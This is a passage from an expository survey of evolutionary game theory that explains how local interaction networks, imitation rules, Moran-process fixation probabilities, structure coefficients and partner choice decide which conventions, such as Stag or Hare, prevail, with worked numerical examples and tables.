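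Weidenholzer (2010), in *Long-run equilibria, dominated strategies, and local interactions*, proved this for any game with a half-dominant strategy and any number of added dominated strategies. If each person has k neighbours on each side, one error can at worst make the person who erred and all 2k neighbours abandon the half-dominant strategy. That strategy recovers if any k + 1 adjacent people still play it, so leaving it requires at least one error for every 3k + 1 people. With 101 people and two neighbours on each side, leaving the half-dominant convention takes at least 15 errors, compared with 34 in the original game, and reaching it takes at most two.

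The strategy therefore remains stable if the population exceeds (k + 1)(3k + 1), which is 21 for k = 2. Without the dominated strategies, the threshold is (k + 1)², or 9 for k = 2. In small populations with wide neighbourhoods, a suitable dominated strategy can still reverse the outcome, as it does under uniform matching. Weidenholzer's published article of the same title (2012) extends the positive result to grids where people interact with a sufficiently small part of the population.

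### How cohesion and distance decide

Opolot's *Contagion, network cohesion and long run stability in evolutionary games* explains these cases by two properties of a network. The first is the share of their neighbours that people have within their own group. If everyone in a group has at least a share c of their neighbours inside it, a strategy can enter from outside only if people will adopt it when no more than a share 1 − c of their neighbours play it. On a ring where everyone has four neighbours, any three adjacent people each have half of their neighbours in the group. A strategy can therefore enter the group if people adopt it once 40 per cent of their neighbours play it, but not if they require 60 per cent.

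The other property is the network's diameter, the number of links between the two people farthest apart. It matters because a strategy may need several waves of contagion to take over. A procedure with repeated rounds finds the strategies that can do so. Given a threshold p, each round keeps a smaller set of strategies such that, whenever at least a share p of a person's opponents play strategies in the set, all of that person's best replies are also in the set. The next round considers only the strategies that remain. In Young's game with p = 1/2, the first round eliminates C and the second eliminates B, which leaves A.

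Opolot proved that if p is low enough for contagion to enter every group, only strategies in the smallest such set are stable on a ring with a sufficiently large diameter. An example, again relabelled, has the same structure as Young's game:

| | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 13 | 9 | 0 |
| **B** | 10 | 11 | 9.1 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 10 |

When a person's four neighbours play only A or B, A displaces B if at least two of them play A. But if three play A and one plays C, B earns 39.1 and A earns 39, so a single C player can lead four neighbours to switch to B. Opolot counted the errors for rings of three sizes, assuming that everyone revises in every period.

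| People | Diameter | Errors to leave A | Errors to leave B | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | B |
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 2 | A and B |
| 16 | 4 | at least 3 | 2 | A |

The game and the number of neighbours are the same in each row. With five people, everyone else is a neighbour of the person who switches to C, so nobody is left for A to spread back from. With 16, even if two people switch to C by mistake, enough people are out of their reach for A to recover.

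Changing the number of neighbours can matter as much as adding people. In a variant where B earns 14 against itself and A earns 12 against B, a person still switches from B to A only if at least 40 per cent of their neighbours play A. If everyone has three neighbours, one neighbour playing A is not enough, and groups of B players can keep playing B. Opolot found that B is then the only stable convention, whatever the size of the ring.

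The argument also extends beyond rings. If nobody has more than Δ neighbours and p is at most 1/Δ, one neighbour is enough to pass on a strategy. Contagion can then spread through any connected network, and the diameter again determines whether the smallest set is selected.

On this account, Kim and Wong's result depends on the network as much as on the dominated strategy. Under uniform matching, everyone is one link from everyone else, so the diameter is 1 at any population size. With only Stag and Hare, one round of elimination leaves only Hare. Adding Spoil raises this to two rounds, so a ring must be longer before Hare is sure to recover from errors.

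## What if people copy successful neighbours?

When people give best replies, Hare is stable on every fixed network. But a person has to know the payoffs of the game to find a best reply. Copying whoever is doing best takes less knowledge, and on a network it can lead to Stag.

The outcome then depends on each person's playing circle, which is everyone they play with, and their observing circle, which is everyone whose strategies and payoffs they can see. The two circles may be the same, but people may also hear how their neighbours' neighbours are doing, or play with strangers and learn only how their friends are doing.

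### Copying one's partners on a ring

Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer (2006), in *Imitation, local interactions, and efficiency*, put people on Ellison's ring, where each plays with the k nearest people on either side. Each person's payoff is the total from these games. Anyone who revises adopts the strategy of whoever earned the most among their partners and themselves. Errors are uniform.

Suppose that k is 1, everyone plays Hare, and three adjacent people switch to Stag by mistake. The middle one earns 8 and the outer two earn 4 each. The outer two see how well the middle one does, so they keep playing Stag. The Hare players next to the block can't see the middle one. Each sees a Stag neighbour who earns 4 and a Hare neighbour who earns 6, so they keep playing Hare and the block stays the same size. If only two adjacent people switch to Stag, both soon switch back, because each earns 4 and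 has a Hare neighbour who earns 5.

In the Stag convention, a block of two Hare players is enough to survive because each earns 5 while its Stag neighbour earns 4. After that, single errors at the edges can lengthen or shorten a block by one person at a time. The conventions differ only in the first step away from them, which takes three errors from Hare and two from Stag, so Hare is the only stable convention. Weidenholzer reports that the risk-dominant strategy always wins on this ring when people see only their two partners.

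Wider circles can reverse this. Suppose k is 3 and six adjacent people switch from Hare to Stag. The two in the middle each have five Stag partners and one Hare partner, so they earn 20. The Hare player just outside the block can see one of them, while the best Hare player in view earns 18, so the Hare player switches to Stag. The next one then does the same, and the block grows until it covers the ring.

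When each person has 2k partners, the highest-earning Stag player whom an edge Hare player can see has only the observer as a Hare partner and earns 4(2k − 1). The highest-earning Hare player in view has only Hare partners and earns 3 × 2k. The Stag player earns more when people have more than four partners. With exactly four, the totals tie at 12, and Stag still spreads if people choose at random between tied strategies. With many partners, one bad match lowers a Stag player's total relatively little, and it matters more that Stag pairs earn 4 and Hare pairs earn 3.

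Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer found that in every coordination game of this kind, the payoff-dominant convention is the only stable one if the circle is large enough. A circle of more than 4k² people is sufficient, because leaving Hare takes at most 2k errors, while leaving Stag takes at least one error in every stretch of 2k people. With 100 people and k = 3, leaving Hare takes at most 6 errors and leaving Stag takes at least 17.

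### Seeing beyond one's partners

The edge Hare players on the narrow ring don't copy Stag because the person who earns 8 is two steps away, too far for them to see. Suppose everyone still plays only with the person on either side, but now sees two people on either side. Three adjacent Stag players are then enough to convert the whole ring. Leaving Stag takes at least 34 errors in a population of 100, because every run of three Stag players has to be broken up, so the stable convention changes from Hare to Stag.

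*Contagion and Efficiency* (Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer, 2008) extended this result to arbitrary networks. If people can see beyond their partners and the playing circles are not too large, the efficient strategy is the only one that can spread from a small group to everyone, even if another strategy is half-dominant. Weidenholzer states that Stag is the only stable convention if the network contains more non-overlapping neighbourhoods than there are people in its smallest neighbourhood. Once everyone in that smallest neighbourhood plays Stag, others see them succeed and copy them. To remove Stag, errors have to disrupt every separate neighbourhood. The condition fails if everyone plays with everyone, because the whole population is then a single neighbourhood.

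Observation matters in a similar way in group games where payoffs depend on the lowest effort in the group. Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer (2010) found in *Imitation and the Role of Information in Overcoming Coordination Failures* that people who see only their partners in these games end up in inefficient conventions on any network.

### Playing with anyone and watching a few

People can also play with a wider circle than the one they observe. Khan (2013), in *Coordination under Global Random Interaction and Local Imitation*, gives the example of punctuality. People have appointments with many different people, but they discuss how these went mainly with their friends. In Khan's model, an even number of people, at least six, meet in random pairs, and each then copies the most successful person they can see. Who sees whom depends on a network that connects the whole population.

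Khan proved that Stag is always stable in this model. If two people play Stag by mistake and happen to meet, each earns 4, their friends copy them, and Stag can spread from friend to friend. Leaving Stag also takes at least two errors, but on some networks two are enough, and then Hare is stable as well.

Khan's example is a line of ten people who each see only the people next to them. Suppose everyone plays Stag, then persons 2 and 3 switch to Hare and meet persons 1 and 4. Person 1 earns nothing and sees only person 2, who earns 2, so person 1 switches to Hare. Person 4 also earns nothing, but sees person 5 earning 4 and stays with Stag. If the three Hare players next meet persons 4, 5 and 6, person 4 no longer sees a successful Stag player and switches too. Further matchings of this kind can spread Hare to the end of the line.

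Two conditions rule this out, and either is enough to make Stag the only stable convention:

- Everyone sees at least four other people. After two errors, at most four people earn less than 4, namely the two who erred and their partners. Anyone who looks at five people, including themselves, therefore sees at least one successful Stag player.
- Everyone sees the same number of people. Joining the two ends of the line into a ring is enough, because person 1 then also sees person 10.

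The first condition can't be weakened much. Khan gives a network of twelve people in which eight see four others, the remaining four see three, and both conventions are stable.

These conclusions hold as long as every matching is possible. So clustering in who plays with whom doesn't change which conventions are stable, as in Robson and Vega-Redondo's model, but clustering in who watches whom can.

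The table compares four arrangements of 100 people on a ring.

| Each person plays with | Each person sees | Errors to leave Hare | Errors to leave Stag | Stable convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on each side | 1 on each side | 3 | 2 | Hare |
| 3 on each side | 3 on each side | at most 6 | at least 17 | Stag |
| 1 on each side | 2 on each side | at most 3 | at least 34 | Stag |
| one random partner | 1 on each side | 2 | at least 3 | Stag |

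### Simulated rings

These proofs cover special cases and let errors become arbitrarily rare. *When are efficient conventions selected in networks?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Farolfi, 2021) explores the cases in between with about 1.12 million simulations. Each ran for 200,000 periods on a ring of 20 to 60 people, with an error probability between 1 and 10 per cent and randomly chosen playing and observing circles. The payoffs were the Stag and Hare payoffs, rescaled, except that two Hare players earned slightly less, the equivalent of 2.8 each.

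Of the time the population spent in either convention, it spent an average of 74.7 per cent in Stag when people could see beyond their playing circle and 39.0 per cent when they could not. The average was 93.6 per cent when the population exceeded (2k + 1)² and 51.3 per cent otherwise. When people could see beyond their playing circle and the population exceeded (2k + 1)², it was 99.2 per cent.

Playing with more people in each period made Stag less common. In simulations where people could not see beyond their playing circle, Stag's share was 51.7 per cent when they played with a random part of the circle each period and 26.4 per cent when they played with the whole circle.

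Wider playing circles also reduced Stag's share, although on a large ring where people see only their partners, Stag cannot spread if each person has just two. The likely reason is that the simulated rings were small. With 60 people, the population exceeds 4k² only if k is 3 or less, and most of the simulated circles were wider than that. But exceeding 4k² is sufficient for Stag to prevail, not necessary. *Imitation, network size, and efficiency* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Farolfi, 2020) reports more than 100,000 earlier simulations in which Stag often prevailed in populations below 4k², with its share falling gradually as they got further below it.

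These percentages are not the long-run shares that stochastic stability describes, because 200,000 periods were often too few for the starting point to stop mattering. Stag's share was 74.0 per cent when most people started with Stag and 37.1 per cent when most started with Hare.

Ille (2011), in *The Dynamics of Norms and Convention under Local Interactions and Imitation*, left out errors and put people on a grid with eight neighbours each. In Stag and Hare, a straight border between the two strategies does not move, because a Hare player there sees Stag players who earn 20 and Hare players who earn 24. But at the corner of a block of Hare players, the diagonal Stag neighbour has seven Stag partners and earns 28. The Hare player at the corner switches to Stag, which exposes the next Hare player, and the block shrinks. Ille found that Stag takes over for a wide range of payoffs if both strategies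 start in large clusters, but that Hare becomes more likely as the circle of neighbours people play with grows relative to the circle they observe.

### Altruists on a ring

Copying can even sustain a strategy that is never a best reply. Eshel, Samuelson and Shaked studied a ring of Altruists and Egoists in *Altruists, Egoists and Hooligans in a Local Interaction Model* (working paper, 1996; *American Economic Review*, 1998). An Altruist gives each neighbour a benefit of 1 and loses C in total. An Egoist gives and loses nothing. Whatever the neighbours do, a person has a higher payoff as an Egoist.

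Each person adopts the strategy with the higher average payoff among themselves and their two neighbours. Suppose the cost C is 0.4 and a long row of Altruists borders a long row of Egoists. The last Altruist earns 0.6 and the Altruist behind earns 1.6. The first Egoist earns 1 and the Egoist behind earns nothing. The first Egoist therefore sees an average of 0.5 for Egoists and 0.6 for the Altruist, and becomes an Altruist. The last Altruist sees an average of 1.1 for Altruists and 1 for the Egoist, and stays an Altruist. The row of Altruists grows in this way whenever C is below 1/2.

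Altruists don't take over completely, because Egoists do well in small groups. Two Egoists between Altruists earn 1 each, more than the 0.6 that the Altruists beside them earn, so they stay Egoists. A lone Egoist earns 2, so both neighbours copy it. The group of three then does worse, the outer two switch back, and the cycle starts again. Groups of Egoists therefore have an average size of two, while a row of Altruists needs at least three people to survive. So if any Altruists survive, they make up at least 60 per cent of the population.

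Copying alone also cannot change a state in which everyone is an Egoist. But three adjacent errors are enough to start the spread of Altruists, while the number of errors needed to eliminate them grows in proportion to the population. Eshel and colleagues proved that in a sufficiently large population, all stochastically stable states have at least 60 per cent Altruists. The result also holds if the population grows while the error rate stays fixed.

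With two neighbours on each side, a higher cost C can help the Altruists. If C is between 5/6 and 1, they survive in the long run and make up at least 5/9 of the population. If C is between 3/4 and 5/6, only the state with no Altruists is stable. In this lower range, rows of just three Altruists can survive, and a particular sequence of single errors can break up a population of such short rows, while leaving the Egoist state takes four errors at once. Eshel and colleagues are cautious about the result for the lower range, because the required sequence becomes very unlikely in a large population.

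Adding a third, partly cooperative strategy can also limit the spread of Altruists. Herings, Peeters and colleagues found this in *Naïve Imitation and Partial Cooperation in a Local Public Goods Model*, and also found that large initial groups of Altruists help the partly cooperative strategy spread.

Eshel and colleagues applied the same copying rule to coordination games. In Stag and Hare with one neighbour on each side, a border between the two strategies does not move, because the players on either side of it each see their own strategy earning more on average. The Hare player sees 5.5 for Hare and 4 for Stag, and the Stag player sees 6 for Stag and 5 for Hare. It again takes three errors to leave Hare but only two to leave Stag, so Hare is stable.

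Other payoffs can make the border move. If Hare earned 3 against Stag and 1.5 against Hare, it would still be risk-dominant, but Stag would spread because the Hare player at the border would see an average of 3.75 for Hare and 4 for Stag. In *Imitation, local interaction, and coordination*, Chen, Chow and Wu (2013) worked out when the two strategies coexist in the long run under this rule.

Even if one strategy is both risk dominant and payoff dominant, other conventions and mixed states can emerge when people see only their two partners and copy the most successful individual, as Chen, Chow and Wu (2012) showed in *Imitation, local interaction, and efficiency*.

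### Bargaining with neighbours

Alexander and Skyrms (1999), in *Bargaining with Neighbors*, asked whether copying neighbours could explain why people split things equally. In their game, two people divide ten dimes. Each demands a number of dimes, and both get what they demanded if the total is ten or less. Otherwise neither gets anything. A population can settle on everyone demanding five, or on a mixture in which some demand four and others six.

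They placed 10,000 people on a 100 by 100 grid. Each person played with their eight neighbours, then copied the most successful one if that neighbour had earned more than they had. For comparison, they gave everyone eight random strangers as neighbours in each round. In some simulations, people instead chose among the more successful strategies they could see, with probabilities proportional to each strategy's success. The table shows how many of 10,000 runs from random starting points ended in each outcome.

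| Outcome | Neighbours, copy the best | Neighbours, copy in proportion | Strangers, copy the best | Strangers, copy in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone demands 5 | 9,972 | 9,973 | 6,833 | 6,964 |
| Demands of 4 and 6 | 26 | 26 | 2,560 | 2,418 |
| Demands of 3 and 7 | 0 | 0 | 550 | 556 |
| Demands of 2 and 8 | 0 | 0 | 54 | 57 |

The copying rule made almost no difference, so the effect comes from playing with and copying the same neighbours. At the edge of a group that demands five, a person who demands six gets at most 30, because three of their neighbours demand five. The adjacent people who demand five get 35, so equal division spreads.

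A person who demands nine can briefly do better. With five neighbours who demand one, they get 45, and everyone around them copies them. But people who demand nine get nothing from each other, and within two more rounds equal division has returned to the places it lost and spread further.

These simulations have no errors, so the frequencies show how many starting points lead to each outcome, not which outcome is stochastically stable. Young had already proved that equal division is stochastically stable when strangers bargain, but Alexander and Skyrms doubted that this could explain the custom, because equal division might take far too long to arise. In a population of 10,000 that has settled on demands of four and six, 1,334 of those who demand six would have to try five at the same time. Among neighbours, a small cluster demanding five is enough, and equal division took over in about sixteen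 rounds on average.

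## What if a single newcomer can take over?

When people copy whoever earned the most, nobody copies a lone Stag player in the Hare convention, because that player earns nothing. Biologists usually use models in which people are more likely to copy high-earning strategies but sometimes copy low-earning ones.

### Copying by chance

The standard example is the Moran process, a model of reproduction in a population of fixed size. In each step, one individual dies at random and another leaves an offspring in its place. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, point out that the same model can describe learning. A random person reconsiders, picks a teacher from the population, and adopts the teacher's strategy. The chance of being picked as a teacher is proportional to fitness:

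fitness = 1 + δ × payoff

The 1 stands for everything that affects a person's success apart from the game. The number δ, called the intensity of selection, measures how much the game matters.

Suppose ten people play Stag and Hare under uniform matching with averaged payoffs, and δ is 0.1. If one person switches from Hare to Stag by mistake, that person earns nothing and has a fitness of 1, while the others each have a fitness of 1.29. Stag is more likely to disappear than to gain a second player, but a run of luck can still carry it to everyone. The probability that this happens without further errors is Stag's fixation probability, ρ_S. For a population of N it is:

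ρ_S = 1 / (1 + Σ_{k=1}^{N−1} Π_{l=1}^{k} g_l / f_l)

Here f_l is the fitness of a Stag player and g_l the fitness of a Hare player when l people play Stag. In the example, ρ_S is 5.6 per cent and ρ_H, the fixation probability of a lone Hare player among Stag players, is 9.6 per cent. If the game had no effect on fitness, both would be 10 per cent, because each of the ten people would be equally likely to be the one whose strategy spreads to everyone.

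### From error counts to shares of time

One error is now enough to leave either convention, so the error counts tie and both conventions are stochastically stable. As in the earlier ties, the constants that error counting leaves out determine how much time the population spends in each.

*Imitation Processes with Small Mutations* (Fudenberg and Imhof, 2006) shows how to calculate these shares. When errors are very rare, the population is almost always in one of the conventions, and each newcomer either takes over or disappears before the next one arrives. The calculation therefore needs only a Markov process that jumps between conventions. The probability of each jump is the probability of the error that starts it, multiplied by the newcomer's fixation probability. With two strategies and equal error rates, Stag's share of the time is ρ_S / (ρ_S + ρ_H), which is 37 per cent in the example.

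The relative frequency of different errors now matters. If people in the Hare convention err twice as often as people in the Stag convention, Stag's share rises from 37 to 54 per cent. In the model of Kandori, Mailath and Rob, a constant factor like this has no effect on which convention is stable.

The outcome also depends on population size. With 100 people instead of ten, Stag's share is about 1 per cent, because a lone Stag player needs a much longer run of luck to take over. In an example by Fudenberg and Imhof with three conventions, whose payoffs are 1, 2.5 and 4, a population of ten spends 72 per cent of its time in the worst convention, while a population of 50 spends 92 per cent in the best. If people who play the middle strategy make mistakes a hundredth as often as the others, the population of ten spends 87 per cent of its time in the middle convention, up from 6 per cent.

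The method also covers cases in which a newcomer can take over in only one direction. If fitness were equal to payoff, a lone Stag player would have a fitness of zero and nobody would copy them, but a lone Hare player could still take over. In the limit, the population would spend all its time at Hare. Fudenberg and Imhof use the same reasoning to recover Ellison's result for best replies on a ring where each player has two neighbours, since a single error there can spread Hare but not Stag.

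Under the Moran process, one error is enough to leave Hare, with or without lucky matches. Lucky matches therefore matter less than in Robson and Vega-Redondo's model, where they reduce the required number of errors to two. Ellison and colleagues give a condition under which a small amount of randomness in matching has little effect. They found that the Moran process meets this condition and Robson and Vega-Redondo's model does not.

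### The structure coefficient

Fixation probabilities depend on who plays with whom and who copies whom. Evolutionary graph theory studies this by placing individuals on a network whose links determine both. The network can therefore change the long-run shares, even though one error is still enough to leave each convention.

Most exact results assume weak selection, meaning that δ is close to zero. Tarnita, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2009), in *Strategy Selection in Structured Populations*, proved that under weak selection, a single number is enough to describe the effect of a population's structure on a game with two strategies. As before, a and b are Stag's payoffs against Stag and Hare, and c and d are Hare's. Selection favours Stag if:

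σa + b > c + σd

The structure coefficient σ depends on the network, the population size, the error rate and the copying rule, but not on the payoffs. When errors are rare, "favours Stag" means ρ_S is greater than ρ_H, so the population spends more than half its time at Stag. When errors are more common, it means Stag players make up more than half the population on average.

The proof uses the fact that payoffs enter the model only after multiplication by δ. When δ is small, terms with δ² and higher powers are negligible, so the condition has to be linear in the payoffs:

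k₁a + k₂b > k₃c + k₄d

If the copying rule treats the strategies alike apart from their payoffs, swapping their names must turn the condition for Stag into the condition for Hare. This requires k₁ = k₄ and k₂ = k₃. If k₂ is positive, dividing by it gives the rule with σ = k₁/k₂. Tarnita and colleagues also assume that payoffs affect either who is copied or who is replaced, and that the other is chosen uniformly at random.

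The coefficient σ measures how much more payoffs between people with the same strategy count than payoffs between people with different strategies. At σ = 1 the rule reduces to risk dominance, and as σ grows it approaches payoff dominance. In Stag and Hare, the condition for Stag is 4σ > 2 + 3σ, which holds when σ is above 2.

This threshold matches the earlier one for assortative matching. If half the population plays each strategy and the index of assortativity is r, people meet their own kind (1 + r)/(1 − r) times as often as the other kind. This ratio is 2 when r is 1/3, the critical index for Stag and Hare.

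Under uniform matching, σ is (N − 2)/N, so selection favours Hare, but the advantage can be very small. In the population of ten, lowering δ from 0.1 to 0.001 raises Stag's share from 37 to 49.85 per cent, and selection still favours Hare. In the error-counting models, by contrast, the share of a convention that is not stochastically stable goes to zero.

### One ring, three ways of copying

Under death-birth updating, a random person reconsiders and copies one of their neighbours, with probabilities proportional to the neighbours' fitness. In a large network where everyone has k neighbours, σ is then (k + 1)/(k − 1). On a ring with one neighbour on each side, σ is 3, so selection favours Stag. With three neighbours, σ is 2 and selection favours neither strategy. With four, σ is 5/3 and selection favours Hare.

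The border between a row of Stag players and a row of Hare players shows why Stag spreads on the ring. The last Stag player earns an average of 2, and the Stag player behind them earns 4. The first Hare player earns 2.5, and the Hare player behind them earns 3. If the first Hare player reconsiders, they choose between a Stag neighbour who earns 2 and a Hare neighbour who earns 3. If the last Stag player reconsiders, they choose between a Stag neighbour who earns 4 and a Hare neighbour who earns 2.5. Stag's advantage of 1.5 in the second case is larger than its disadvantage of 1 in the first, so the border tends to move in Stag's favour.

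Birth-death updating reverses the order. The model first picks a teacher from the whole population, with probability proportional to fitness, and a random neighbour then copies the teacher. The border moves only if the teacher is the last Stag player, who earns 2, or the first Hare player, who earns 2.5. Hare therefore tends to spread, by the same comparison that makes it risk-dominant.

A third rule is like death-birth updating, except that people also count their own strategy among those they might copy. *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* gives a threshold of k + 2 for this rule in a game of costly help, where death-birth updating has k. This makes σ equal to (k + 3)/(k + 1). On a ring, σ is 5/3, so selection favours Hare.

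The table compares the rules for 100 people with δ = 0.1 and very rare errors.

| How people meet and copy | σ in a large population | Stag's share of time |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform matching, teacher from the whole population | 1 | 1% |
| Ring, death-birth | 3 | 83% |
| Ring, death-birth with own strategy included | 5/3 | 16% |
| Ring, birth-death | 1 | 1.5% |

In a finite population, death-birth updating gives σ = [(k + 1)N − 4k] / [(k − 1)N]. On a ring with one neighbour on each side, selection therefore favours Stag only if there are more than eight people. With three neighbours each, σ is below 2 in every finite population, so selection favours Hare.

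These results are almost the reverse of those for people who copy their most successful partner. On a large ring with one neighbour on each side, copying the most successful partner selects Hare, while death-birth updating favours Stag. With three neighbours on each side, copying selects Stag, while death-birth updating, with σ = 7/5, favours Hare. *Evolutionary game theory* (2009) warns that outcomes under weak and strong selection are not comparable, and that weak selection largely suppresses the influence of population structure.

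People may also copy neighbours they don't play with. If each person plays with h people and copies from g people, and l people belong to both groups, σ in a large population is (gh + l)/(gh − l) under death-birth updating. If everyone on a ring plays with one person on each side but copies from two on each side, σ is 10/6 and selection favours Hare. When people copy the best instead, the same wider range of people to copy made Stag stable.

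### Why the order of birth and death matters

Much of this literature studies cooperation in the donation game, in which a person can accept a cost to give a partner a larger benefit. Selection favours cooperation only when the ratio of benefit to cost exceeds a critical value, R. Tarnita and colleagues showed that σ = (R + 1)/(R − 1). For Stag and Hare, σ is above 2 when R is between 1 and 3.

*Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* (Chen, McAvoy and Nowak, 2016) considers weak selection on networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours. It proved that cooperation is never favoured under birth-death updating, however the first cooperators are arranged. Cooperation can be favoured under death-birth updating, and placing two cooperators next to each other can lower the benefit-to-cost ratio required.

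Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013) found this troubling because real populations don't alternate strictly between one birth and one death. In *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, they proposed a model that mixes the birth-death and death-birth rules. *Understanding the rift between update rules in Evolutionary Graph Theory* (2025) traces a related disagreement to the intrinsic death rate, which can turn a star network from an amplifier of natural selection into a suppressor.

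In models of convention, the choice of updating rule depends on how people learn. Death-birth updating fits people who decide to reconsider and then look at what those around them do, while birth-death updating fits cases where successful people spread their habits to those nearby.

### Any network

In most real networks, some people have more neighbours than others. In *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016) found a formula for σ under death-birth updating on any network, including those whose links differ in strength.

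Their method follows strategies back in time. Alice copied her strategy from a neighbour, who copied it from one of their own neighbours, and so on, so its history is a random walk on the network. If the walks that start from Alice and Bob have met, both got their strategy from the same person. Let t_n be the average time until two such walks meet when they start at the two ends of a random walk of n steps. Then:

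σ = (−t₁ + t₂ + t₃) / (t₁ + t₂ − t₃)

The distances of two and three steps appear because, when a person reconsiders, their neighbours compete to be copied. These neighbours are two steps apart, and each one's payoff depends on people one step further away. A computer can find the meeting times by solving a system of linear equations. For strong selection, no comparably efficient general method exists unless P = NP, which would mean that a large class of apparently hard computing problems is easy.

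On a star, every walk with an odd number of steps goes from the hub to an outer person or from an outer person to the hub, so t₁ = t₃ and σ is 1. Selection therefore favours Hare. But if a link joins the hubs of two large stars, R is 5/2 and σ is 7/3, so selection favours Stag.

Strong ties between pairs also help Stag. Suppose everyone in a large population has four neighbours. If all four links are equally strong, R is 4 and selection favours Hare. R falls if everyone plays with and copies one neighbour more often than the other three. Once that link is more than three times as strong as each of the others, R is below 3 and selection favours Stag, although everyone still has four neighbours.

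Allen and colleagues calculated R for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 people. It was positive in 71 per cent of them, and every positive value was larger than the average number of neighbours. So none of these networks with an average of three or more neighbours per person would favour Stag in the running game. Simulations with a fitness cost of 2.5 per cent closely matched the formula.

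Several papers from 2026 apply the same method to other kinds of behaviour. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* covers games that change at random, and uses the meeting times of three walks as well as two. *Strategy evolution on networks under payoff uncertainty and risk preference* uses meeting times for up to four walks, because the value of a risky payoff can depend on several people's strategies at once. In *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations*, the critical ratio is again a quotient of two numbers calculated from meeting times. The last two papers derive their fixation probabilities for weak selection, so they do not extend the range of δ.

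### More strategies and more players

With three or more strategies and rare errors, each newcomer still faces only one other strategy at a time. Under weak selection, one can therefore give each strategy i a score by adding up the following expression over its rivals j, where a_ij is what i earns against j:

σa_ii + a_ij − a_ji − σa_jj

The population spends the most time at the strategy with the highest score. In Young's game with strategies A, B and C, the scores under uniform matching in a large population are 3, 5 and −8, so the population spends the most time at B. On a large ring with death-birth updating, the scores are 9, 5 and −14, so it spends the most time at A. Counting errors under best replies led to the same change from B to A.

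Rules of this kind have limits when several strategies are present. *Spatial Evolutionary Games with small selection coefficients* (2014) shows that the σ rule for two strategies matches an analysis of infinite lattices, but that a general formula for more strategies can differ from it. *Fixation probabilities for multi-allele Moran dynamics with weak selection* (2026) calculates what happens when a population without network structure starts with a mixture of three strategies in a coordination game, using a formula that closely matches a million simulated runs.

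When people play in groups, one coefficient is no longer enough. Suppose d people play together. Let a_j be the payoff of a Stag player, and b_j the payoff of a Hare player, when j of the others play Stag. Peña, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs*, use the condition:

Σ_{j=0}^{d−1} σ_j (a_j − b_{d−1−j}) > 0

Each σ_j is the weight on a group in which j of the others play Stag. For a large ring where everyone plays one game with both neighbours, Peña and colleagues found that the condition reduces to a₁ + a₂ > b₁ + b₀. The payoffs a₀ and b₂ drop out because nobody at the border between two rows has two neighbours playing the other strategy.

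Suppose catching a stag takes all three hunters, and a Hare player always earns 2. On the ring, selection favours Stag if each hunter's share of the stag is worth more than 4. In a large population with random groups of three, the share must be worth more than 6. With four hunters, the threshold is 8 in random groups, but only about 6.4 on a large network where everyone has three neighbours.

The figure 6.4 comes from an approximation that assumes a network without loops. In simulations, the approximation worked well for random networks but not for lattices or wider rings, where a person's neighbours are often linked to each other. Peña and colleagues also simulated a game in which one volunteer bears a cost to benefit the whole group. On rings and lattices where each person had six or more neighbours, volunteering needed a higher ratio of benefit to cost than in a population with no structure.

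## What if people choose their partners?

On a fixed network, a Stag player whose neighbours switch to Hare has to switch too or earn nothing from them. In practice, people can also move away, drop a partner or look for a new one. This often helps Stag, but the effect depends on what people can change at the same time and whether they care how many partners they have.

### Moving to another place

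On Ellison's ring, Hare spreads from neighbour to neighbour. Ely (2002) argued that if people can choose where to play, a Hare player's neighbours move away instead of switching to Hare.

Weidenholzer works through Ely's model with two islands. Each person plays with everyone on their own island and cares about the average payoff. Anyone who revises chooses the best combination of island and strategy, and anyone who errs picks both at random. A person alone on an island earns less than in either convention.

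Suppose 100 people share one island and all play Hare. By mistake, one of them moves to the empty island and plays Stag. Anyone who follows and also plays Stag earns 4 instead of 3, so the whole population can move without another error. Once everyone plays Stag, if a few people go to the other island and play Hare, nobody follows, because Hare earns only 3. Leaving Stag therefore takes 40 errors, as under uniform matching, so Stag is stable.

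Oechssler (1997) looked instead at how a population's starting state affects the outcome. Once any place has settled on Stag, everyone moves there, and at least one place is more likely to do so if there are many places with few people in each. For example, suppose 100 people each start with Stag or Hare at the toss of a coin, and each place settles on a convention before anyone moves. The probability that at least one place settles on Stag is less than 3 per cent if all 100 people live in one place, but roughly 85 per cent or more if they live in ten places of ten.

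### When there isn't room for everyone

Anwar (2002) limited how many people each island can hold. Suppose each has room for 70 of the 100 people. If the people on one island play Stag, it fills up, and the 30 people left on the other keep playing Hare because everyone around them does.

Turning the full island from Stag to Hare takes 28 errors. When everyone plays Hare, people drift between the islands, and at times only 30 live on one. Turning that island to Stag then takes 18 errors. Everyone can also play Stag, but it takes 18 errors to reach that state from the divided one, with Stag on one island and Hare on the other, and only 12 to leave it. The divided state is therefore the stable outcome.

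If each island has room for only 55 people, it takes 22 errors to turn the full Stag island to Hare and 27 to turn the smaller Hare island to Stag, so Hare is stable on both islands. In a large population with these payoffs, the two conventions coexist if each island can hold more than 60 per cent of the people.

People who refuse to leave home have the same effect as a lack of room. Bilancini and Boncinelli (2015) note in *Social Coordination with Locally Observable Types* that if Anwar's islands differ in size, the smaller one plays Stag. According to Weidenholzer, Dieckmann found in a model of imitation that restricted movement can keep Stag from prevailing, but that Stag can still prevail when people don't know exactly what others play elsewhere or can't always choose where they end up.

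### Paying for each partner

Someone who moves to another island leaves all their partners at once. *Network formation and social coordination* (Goyal and Vega-Redondo, 2005) models people who choose their partners one by one. Each person can link to anyone without asking, but pays a cost κ for every link they form. Payoffs add up over links, and anyone who revises chooses a strategy and a set of links at the same time.

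In the version that Weidenholzer analyses, only the person who pays for a link earns from it. At any positive cost, a Stag player then links only to other Stag players. A Hare player links to everyone as long as κ is below 2. If a share x of the others play Stag, the payoffs per potential partner are:

Stag: (4 − κ)x

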